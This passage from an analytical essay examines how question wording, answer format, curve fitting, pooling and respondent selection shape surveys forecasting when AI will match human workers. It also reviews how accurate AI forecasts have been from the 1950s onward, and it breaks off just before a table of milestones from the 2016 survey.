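In the 2023 ESPAI, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast 69 years later. Respondents asked when machines could do every task gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random, so both groups should have held similar views about AI.

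Whether the survey supports a claim about "a few decades" depends largely on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. The forecast for tasks passes 50 percent in 2047, while the forecast for occupations has reached only 20 percent by 2051, 28 years after the survey.

### Every task and every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can beat workers at every task on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility are the same for both questions.

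High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL). A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates and checks on their recovery. If machines do each of these tasks better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what a human surgeon would still do better. "Working as a surgeon" could also count as one large task, which the "every task" in HLMI's definition would then include.

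On this reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because "every task" may include things that nobody does for a living, and FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built". Respondents nevertheless predicted that FAOL would arrive later than HLMI.

Earlier surveys also found a gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The gap is much smaller for low probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

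### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions. For example, only people answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those answering about occupations could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later.

The risk of disaster would have to be very large to explain the gap. The HLMI forecast reaches 80 percent in about 2110, around the time the FAOL forecast reaches 50 percent. For disasters alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to put the chance of one bad enough to prevent full automation at 37.5 percent (0.625 × 80 = 50). Even a risk that large would not explain the gap in earlier years. The HLMI forecast is 20 percent in 2031, and the same proportional reduction would leave 12.5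 percent, but the FAOL forecast does not reach 10 percent until 2037.

Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well defined, like the problems on which AI researchers test their systems, and so thought that a job is more than its tasks. A machine might write a manager's reports and plan her meetings without being able to decide what the department should do next. That decision is also a task, so if respondents didn't count it as one, the 2047 date is a forecast of something easier than the definition describes.

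The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before they dated FAOL, respondents dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. Someone who has just written "100 years" for that occupation can hardly write "25 years" for all occupations. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Many were apparently thinking of jobs close to their own, whose difficulties they know well.

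Answers about single tasks support this explanation. Respondents in 2023 gave a later date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help than for HLMI, even though HLMI includes that task. Neither question mentions occupations, so the word "occupation" cannot explain the difference. People seem to give later dates when they consider a particular hard task than when they consider "every task" in general.

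That explanation seems to me the best supported, but the survey did not isolate its effect. In a future survey, researchers could ask some people about FAOL without the preceding list, and ask others to name the hardest task they can think of before they forecast when HLMI will arrive.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The answer format also has a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

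The effect of wording is visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median answers from 2023, which Tom Adamczewski published for AI Impacts. The longest period in the HLMI question is 40 years instead of 50 because of an old mistake, which the organisers kept to make the surveys comparable.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
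| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance within 40 years | 50 percent | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10 percent |

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the fixed-years format doubles the wait at both comparable points, from 5 to 10 years for a 10 percent chance and from 20 to 40 years for a 50 percent chance. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the wait for a 10 percent chance grows only from 40 to 50 years. When both the format and the description of the event change, the median chance within 20 years falls from 50 percent to 2 percent, even though the two events seem nearly the same.

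The effect also appears when the event is specific and near. When people were asked how likely machines were to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043 (the fixed-years format), the median answer was 50 percent. When people were asked when the chance would reach 50 percent (the fixed-probabilities format), only about 15 percent gave a date later than 2043.

The cause is unclear. People asked when something will happen can easily think of an answer like "twenty years", whereas people asked for a probability may be more cautious. The fixed-probabilities wording also suggests that the chance will reach 90 percent, because respondents are asked when it will.

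Some respondents may have misread the fixed-years questions. Suppose someone answers 20, 30 and 50 percent for 10, 20 and 40 years, meaning a 20 percent chance in the first ten years, 30 percent in the next ten and 50 percent in the 20 after that. She is certain of HLMI within 40 years, but the analysts would read her answer as an even chance by then. Grace and colleagues discarded 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to 100, but only from people who had made an obvious error elsewhere. They discarded another 555 because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative chances. These are few of the 17,793 answers they checked, so misreading probably explains only a little of the doubling. Any remaining misreadings would make the fixed-years dates too late.

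Neither format is clearly better. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, 1,147 people answered 36 forecasting questions both ways. When people gave values for fixed probabilities, their accuracy was more consistent from question to question, so researchers needed fewer questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones. But people also made more mistakes in that format and showed more signs of not understanding it. These results may not carry over to ESPAI, because the study's other format asked for the probability of separate ranges, while ESPAI's asks for the probability of an event by successive deadlines. A format that ranks forecasters reliably could also still push all their dates in the same direction.

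The effect matters for the 90 percent claim because the 2018 survey used only the fixed-probabilities format. Its median date for AI doing 90 percent of human tasks was 2043, 25 years after the survey. If the other format had doubled the wait, as it did for HLMI, the date would have been 2068.

### From three answers to one curve

Besides the wording, the forecast depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and how they combine those curves. Grace and colleagues combine them by taking the mean.

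Suppose Ana gives an event a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening within about 1, 5 and 17 years. Ben's figures are 3, 20 and 66 years, and Chloe's are 15, 100 and 332. The simplest gamma curve fits each forecast closely. The chance that the event has not happened halves every 5 years on Ana's curve, every 20 on Ben's and every 100 on Chloe's. The table shows the probability, in percent, that the event has happened.

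| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 16 | 3 | 23 | 16 |
| 20 | 94 | 50 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 75 | 24 | 66 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 50 | 82 | 97 |

The mean curve reaches 20 percent after about 4 years, 50 percent after 18 and 80 percent after 86. The median curve, which is Ben's, reaches those levels after about 6, 20 and 46 years. The two methods give nearly the same date for 50 percent, but their dates for 80 percent are 40 years apart because Chloe's more doubtful forecast lowers the mean for a century.

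AI Impacts found the same pattern in the real answers for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. The median probability is lower than the mean for early years and higher for later years, so using the median makes the group look more confident about when the event will happen.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly. In the raw 2023 answers, the mean wait for an even chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. The mean is presumably so high because the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years.

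The gamma curve itself causes less trouble than one might expect. Because it has two parameters, it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's three points, but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98 percent. This happened partly because the rule for choosing the best curve treats an error of ten percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the scale, even though going from 90 to almost 100 percent removes nearly all of a person's doubt and is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50 to 60.

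Adamczewski estimated that the rule produced extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of the answers he examined. He tried a better rule and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski's more consequential proposal was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two equal weight. He also used the median and the flexible curves. The table compares his dates with those from the original method. (His recalculated date for an even chance of FAOL is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

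| | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled answers, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling the answers to the two questions moves the date for an even chance from the commonly cited 2047 to 2073. More surprisingly, the pooled date for an 80 percent chance is 2103, earlier than the date from either question alone. Averaging the two sets of curves could not produce this, because the average always lies between them. The early date must come mainly from using the median, which gives less weight to people who think full automation may take many centuries.

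For 2080 and 2100, the answers about FAOL form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 percent. The mean falls between them, at a probability few respondents would give, but the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a small number of people change their answers. Adamczewski expressed "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

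Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, would give more weight to extreme answers. It multiplies the odds instead of adding them. If two people put the chance of an event at 1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric method gives 3.2 percent. If the more doubtful person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls to 5.05 percent and the geometric result falls to 1 percent. But the method fails when anyone is completely certain, because a single answer of zero can make the result zero, and many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0 or 100 percent.

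One argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL results is that a single date would make it harder for people to pick whichever result they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that and the later FAOL date. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers mostly see the earlier date.

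The argument against pooling the answers is that 2073 is not a forecast for any question respondents were asked. If they understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events, the pooled date describes neither. If they understood them as the same event, the 69-year gap means that they have no settled opinion about when it will happen, and pooling does not create one. Adamczewski acknowledges a version of this objection but replies that the published HLMI forecast already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely. That is a fair point, though it could equally be a reason to separate those answers too.

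His advice to publish the range of opinion is easier to accept, because the choice between mean and median doesn't affect how widely respondents disagreed. In the pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1 percent and 60 percent.

### Percentages and odds

Wording had a much larger effect in research on risks to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated such risks. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

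The institute then reworded the questions for people from the same sample. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate for extinction fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

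The new version changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show that odds alone lower people's estimates. Readers of the announcement suggested ways to test the two changes separately, for example by showing the same rare events with percentages, or by showing odds with only common events.

How far the result applies to experts is also uncertain. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. One reader replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Some evidence suggests that experts can use percentages for very small risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, reports that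 experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 percent. But they could start from a historical record for asteroids, which doesn't exist for AI. Karger says of very small risks in general that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Questions about when AI will match people mostly concern larger probabilities, such as an even chance, which is easy to picture as either 50 percent or 1 in 2. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey supplies the probabilities and respondents choose only the years, so they never have to estimate a tiny chance. Small probabilities appear in the fixed-years format, where the median chance of FAOL within ten years was zero. Asked for odds, some of those respondents might have written 1 in 1,000 and others 1 in a million, but the difference would hardly affect the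 date by which they expect an even chance.

The experiment is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask for dates, because it suggests that examples can strongly influence answers. The list of occupations before the FAOL question may have a similar effect by reminding people of work that is hard to automate. Careful definitions do not necessarily prevent this. Karger says the institute spent about six months on its definitions and used three pages to define a catastrophe caused by AI. Such a definition can get people to answer the same question, but they still have to turn a vague feeling into a number.

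### What random assignment and repetition can show

The ESPAI results look more sensitive to wording than those of other surveys partly because the organisers tested for it, assigning question formats at random and publishing the difference in answers. Müller and Bostrom used a single definition, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a single answer format, so nobody can tell how much those choices moved their dates. LEAP's questions about what its panel will agree on could also shift its forecasts.

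Wording does not always affect the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research. A randomly assigned half saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models, which made no measurable difference to their answers. Three differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. Large effects seem more likely when respondents have little evidence to draw on, as when they estimate the date of an event that may be a century away.

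Large samples do not remove the effect of a question's format. Averaging many answers can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but if the format makes everyone's dates later, the average will be later too.

Comparisons over time are safer than the dates themselves, because a format that adds 17 years to the forecast in every survey doesn't affect the change from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for an even chance moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities format, with the most extreme answers removed, the average for FAOL fell by about 38 years, with a margin of error from 13 to 62. The size of the change is very uncertain for FAOL, but under both wordings respondents expected full automation sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

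The wordings agree less well over the longer period, from 2016 to 2022. The date for an even chance hardly moved for HLMI but went from 2138 to 2164 for FAOL. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of that change may be due to chance. Someone who followed only the FAOL results would still have concluded that researchers were becoming more doubtful.

Researchers may also interpret the same question differently from one survey to the next. Someone who read "every task" in 2016 may have thought of robots and factories, while someone who read it in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, may have thought of writing and programming. Part of the 13-year change in the forecast could therefore reflect a change in how researchers understood the question.

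## Do the people who answer represent the field?

Nobody can be sure that the people who answer represent the field. The 2023 ESPAI reached about 18,500 researchers, and 85 percent of them did not take part. The organisers' own checks suggest that non-response did not distort the forecast dates much. The choice of whom to invite seems to matter more. In 2018, people at a conference on human-level AI expected AI to handle 90 percent of human tasks in about half the time that other AI researchers expected.

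Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who ignore the invitation. Selection bias arises when the people invited differ from the group the results are supposed to describe.

### The 85 percent who did not answer

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92 percent of the roughly 21,800 authors on their list. AI Impacts reports that 1,607 of the addresses failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. The survey had 2,778 participants, a response rate of 15 percent.

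A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if researchers with different views respond at the same rate. Suppose half of all researchers think HLMI will probably arrive by 2047 and half think it probably won't. If 15 percent of each group respond, the sample matches the field. If 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second respond, the overall rate is still 15 percent, but two thirds of respondents think HLMI will probably arrive by 2047.

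Grace and colleagues argue that a 15 percent response rate is normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but about 10 percent could be expected when a survey was sent to more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate reflects well on the organisers' efforts, but the results could still be biased.

Response rates also depend on whether they count everyone who started the survey or only those who finished it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7.6 percent for its 2024 survey, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3 percent completed it, compared with about 14 percent for ESPAI.

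The ESPAI organisers tried to stop people's opinions from influencing who took part. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They offered everyone $50, after people in a pilot responded much more often when offered a reward. Of those who answered any question, 95 percent reached the end, compared with 73 percent in 2022, so few can have left because they disliked the later questions.

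The organisers also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person on the list, so roughly one in ten did.

These imbalances affect the forecast only if the groups give different dates. Most of the characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had no statistically significant link with the date respondents gave for HLMI. For citations, though, they compared four groups of only 53 to 63 people, and a ten-year difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. The check is therefore only weak evidence that the missing senior researchers would not have changed the forecast.

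Region was the clearest exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and AI Impacts estimates that such people were 84 percent as likely as average to respond. They made up 39 percent of those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46 percent, which would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

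### What the checks cannot rule out

The comparison of respondents with nonrespondents used only public information, so, like LEAP's weighting, it could not show whether people who find AI exciting were more likely to answer.

Grace and colleagues have some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain it would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the aggregate forecast for that year only from 50 to about 46 percent.

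But people who have thought "a lot" about the subject may well be keener to respond too, since the questionnaire described "a lot" as having thought enough to have one's own views. On a similar question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 1,113 people, or about 40 percent of everyone who took part, said they had thought about the subject either "a lot" or "a great deal".

In her best reply, Katja Grace recalculated the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster using only people who had given the social impacts little or very little thought, and it was still 5 percent. The same calculation for the HLMI date would be more useful here, and anyone could do it because the anonymised answers are public.

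She also suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the higher payment persuaded reluctant researchers to answer, and they predicted later dates than everyone else, the organisers would have direct evidence of bias and could estimate its size. Without such an experiment, the views of the 85 percent who didn't respond are a matter of judgment, and they strongly affect the average. If nonrespondents gave HLMI an average chance of 40 percent by 2047 instead of 50, the average for everyone on the list would be 41.5 percent.

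### Dates half as far away at one conference

The 2018 survey had a 40 percent response rate, higher than ESPAI's. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues sent it only to people who had already agreed in person to take part, so the rate leaves out everyone who declined at the conference.

More important for the results, more than a quarter of the complete responses came from the Prague conference on human-level AI, and the rest from the two general AI conferences in Stockholm. To compare the two groups, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. In simplified form, their equation was:

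log(years) = a + b × conference + effects of job, region and gender

Here "years" is the number of years until a respondent thinks the event has an even chance of having happened, and "conference" is 1 for Prague and 0 for Stockholm. Changing "conference" from 0 to 1 adds b to the logarithm of "years", which multiplies "years" by e^b. For narrow systems doing 90 percent of tasks, b was −0.676, so the multiplier is 0.51. For one broadly capable system, b was −0.687, so the multiplier is 0.50. If someone in Stockholm expected to wait 30 years, a similar person in Prague would expect to wait about 15.

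This assumes natural logarithms, the default in R, the software Gruetzemacher and colleagues used. With base-10 logarithms the ratio would be about a fifth. The estimate is also imprecise, because the published significance level implies that the Prague dates for narrow systems could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to nearly four fifths as far away as the Stockholm dates.

The well-known date of 2043, which comes from the survey's main result, a median of 25 years, depends partly on how many email addresses the researchers happened to collect in each city. By a rough calculation, the median would have been about 30 years (2048) without the respondents from Prague and about 15 years (2033) without those from Stockholm.

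For one broadly capable system, the Prague attendees were about as uncertain as the other group, relative to how long they expected to wait. Their wait was 0.50 times as long, and the gap between their dates for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance was 0.49 times as large. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the attendees as less uncertain because fewer years separated those two dates, but halving every expected wait would halve the gap too.

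Another poll at the Prague conference produced even earlier dates. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, 37 percent of respondents thought people would create human-level AI within ten years, 28 percent thought it would take 20 years, and 2 percent said it would never happen. The article gives no sample size and loosely defines human-level AI as either the last step before AGI or AGI itself. The companies that ran the poll, GoodAI and SingularityNET, had a stake in the subject. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, said at the conference that human-level AI was less than ten years away.

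Such a conference attracts people who forecast early dates for human-level AI, since a researcher who thinks it is a century away has little reason to spend a week in Prague discussing it. The attendees may also have thought about the question more carefully than most researchers have. The regression can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show which conference's attendees were better forecasters.

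### Region and profession

In the 2016 ESPAI, Asian respondents gave dates for HLMI 44 years earlier than North American respondents did. Grace and colleagues found that Asian respondents' dates were also significantly earlier in 2022 and 2023. The difference in 2023 was 11 years, but the comparison group that year also included Europe and other regions.

The 2018 survey suggests the opposite. Its regression implies that people living in Asia gave dates nearly twice as far away as people living in North America for narrow systems doing 90 percent of tasks. Neither region differed significantly from the mixed group the researchers used as a baseline, so the difference may be due to chance.

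The surveys also classified people differently. ESPAI goes by where they earned their first degree, while the 2018 survey went by where they lived. Someone who earned a first degree in Beijing and lives in California would therefore count as Asian in ESPAI and as North American in the 2018 survey. If researchers who move to America tend to expect fast progress, both results could be right.

Toby Walsh's 2017 survey compared experts with non-experts. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2065 among 200 authors from AI conferences and 2061 among 101 robotics experts. It was 2039 among the non-experts, who were 548 readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players.

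All three groups answered the same question, so a difference in definitions can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. But lack of expertise may be only part of the explanation. Walsh's non-experts chose to read about a machine beating humans and then to answer a survey about it, so they were probably keener on AI than the general public.

People who know more about AI don't consistently give earlier or later dates. Walsh's experts gave later dates than amateurs, but the Prague attendees, who specialize in human-level AI, gave earlier dates than other experts. The AI and robotics authors differed by only four years, even though robotics researchers should know much more about the physical tasks that machines would have to do.

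### Four recent groups

Surveys and interviews since 2024 have reached very different people. Only one of the four in the table produced a date.

| Group | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | 4,260 | Is AGI inevitable? | 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed |
| AAAI community, published 2025 | 475 | Will scaling up current AI approaches produce AGI? | 76 percent said unlikely or very unlikely |
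| Company and academic researchers, 2025 | 25 | Will AI automate AI research, and what would follow? | 20 called this one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | When will AI be able to automate more than 90 percent of roles? | Median date for an even chance: 2033 |

The results in the top row come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who deliberately gave no definition of AGI. They invited a much broader group than ESPAI did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

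The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, runs one of the six conferences ESPAI used. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a study by a panel of 24 experienced researchers led by Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about 20 percent were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53 percent came from North America.

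The AAAI question is about a method and gives no date. A researcher could think scaling up current approaches will fail and still expect a new approach to produce AGI by 2035. Another could think scaling will succeed, but only after 50 years of building larger computers. So the 76 percent who doubted scaling did not necessarily think AGI is far away, and their answers don't contradict the 2047 date from ESPAI. The answers are also more than a year and a half old, and "current AI approaches" now covers methods that respondents had not seen.

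The 2026 survey of safety leaders bears more directly on the 90 percent claim. That February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people due to attend. The organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody adopted them.

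The median date was 2030 for a 25 percent chance and 2033 for a 50 percent chance. Individual dates for a 50 percent chance ranged from 2027 to 2045, so all 59 were earlier than the ESPAI aggregate of 2047. Most were also earlier than the 2018 median of 2043, even though completely automating 90 percent of roles should be harder than automating 90 percent of tasks. One respondent said they would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because robots would be the limiting factor.

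These 59 people are far from typical. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25 percent. Similar questions in ESPAI, most of them with no deadline, had medians of 5 or 10 percent. People who think AGI is distant have less reason to work on AI safety, so few of them will attend a summit of the field's leaders. The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take these risks seriously. It also includes only people who let the organisers publish their answers.

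Some of the difference from ESPAI must come from timing, since more than two years of progress separate the surveys. Nobody has asked a broad sample of researchers the summit's question in 2026, so there is no way to tell how much comes from timing and how much from who was asked.

### What company employees know and want

Most of these surveys include few of the people who build the most advanced AI systems. Industry researchers were less likely than others to respond to ESPAI, and employees of the leading labs were less willing than others to join LEAP. Interviews can partly fill this gap. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics.

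The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups agreed that systems would get better at programming and mathematics, and only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

Company employees may know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release. One former employee said his colleagues were confident because they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. If that happens, academics will be judging progress from increasingly outdated products.

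AI companies want to impress investors, and some interviewees thought that this encourages exaggeration. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. Anonymity helps with exaggeration, since an anonymous answer can't raise a company's share price, but employees who sincerely expect rapid progress would still give early dates.

Academics face pressures too. Interviewees described a culture that rewards criticism, where people remember decades of failed promises about AI and see talk of runaway progress as slightly disreputable. One said that academics who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Professors might therefore give late dates for reasons that have little to do with evidence, just as companies might give early ones.

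Field and colleagues did not set out to measure how common these views are. They chose interviewees partly for their writing on AI improving itself, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews explain why the groups might disagree, but seven company researchers are too few to show what thousands of their colleagues think.

### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

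A forecast about 90 percent of human tasks requires knowledge of both AI and the tasks. AI researchers know about AI, but few of them know in detail what a midwife or a tax inspector does. The median ESPAI respondent had also worked in their area of AI for only five years.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical influences on AI. Asking respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption makes the task easier, because they can ignore how quickly hospitals or tax offices buy new software. But investment, regulation and the supply of computer chips still affect how fast research advances, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of those. This is a good reason to survey economists and policy specialists too, as LEAP does.

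O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of their views. Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on assumptions about what it will do. She prefers the stated guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

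Both can be right, because a range of researchers' forecasts can inform a decision even if the median is a poor prediction. This requires surveys to report the range. Reporting only one date encourages the misuse that O'Donovan and colleagues worry about.

According to research in the sociology of technology, the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this pattern poorly, since researchers at the leading companies were the most likely to see a clear path ahead. Perhaps the pattern doesn't hold for AI, or perhaps commercial pressure and the hiring of people who already believe in the technology outweigh it. Comparing past forecasts by company researchers and academics with what happened would be a better test than asking either group how confident it feels.

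## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were decades too early, while most forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 have underestimated progress. Neither record directly shows how well people can predict when AI will do 90 percent of human tasks, because the early forecasts were guesses about general intelligence by a few individuals, and the recent ones were mostly about test scores a year or so ahead.

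### Predictions from 1957 to 1972

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, a more ambitious goal, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate of the remaining wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People often quote the sentence from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because Simon predicted in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving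 equipment.

That context softens the prediction less than it seems to, because people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. Simon also distinguished what would be technologically possible from what would make economic sense. Although his forecast about jobs was mild, his forecast about what machines would be able to do was bold and turned out to be wrong.

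The early prediction most like the 90 percent claim came from Marvin Minsky, who was convinced in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, a generation later. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that this would happen within ten years.

Other scientists were more careful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had helped start the field, was giving a range of five to 500 years.

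Michie's 1972 poll gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a majority in the same poll expected it to take 50 years or more. Both accounts can be right if enough people in the middle group meant exactly 50 years.

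The 27 percent whose forecast period ended in 1992 were plainly wrong. The middle group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and how wrong they were depends on what counts as adult human intelligence. Michie didn't ask respondents how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Still, the poll's forecasts were much less rash than those of Good, Simon or Minsky.

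### Can famous predictions stand for the field?

The famous predictions are a poor sample of what researchers believed. Most early AI publications gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. He also looked at a collection of 65 published predictions by individuals, most of them from later decades. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He counts another 29 as "other", but only 19 would fit the total of 65.) Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992.

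The collection's compilers worked for an institute with links to both the futurists and the interviews, so the collection may overrepresent predictions that were easy for them to find. Someone with contacts in machine learning might have collected quite different ones.

Some quoted forecasts are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the reporter had made it up. The same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot travelling around the moon for months, although the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

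*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and marked one as correct, the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the same year. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks bold ones. The result shows that bold public claims often miss their deadlines, but it can't be used to judge the accuracy of researchers in general.

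### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The 2016 ESPAI is more useful because many researchers gave dates for specific achievements, and some of those dates have now passed. The table shows the date by which they gave each achievement an even chance, taken from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The last column is a judgment based on what AI systems can generally do, not on a formal test.

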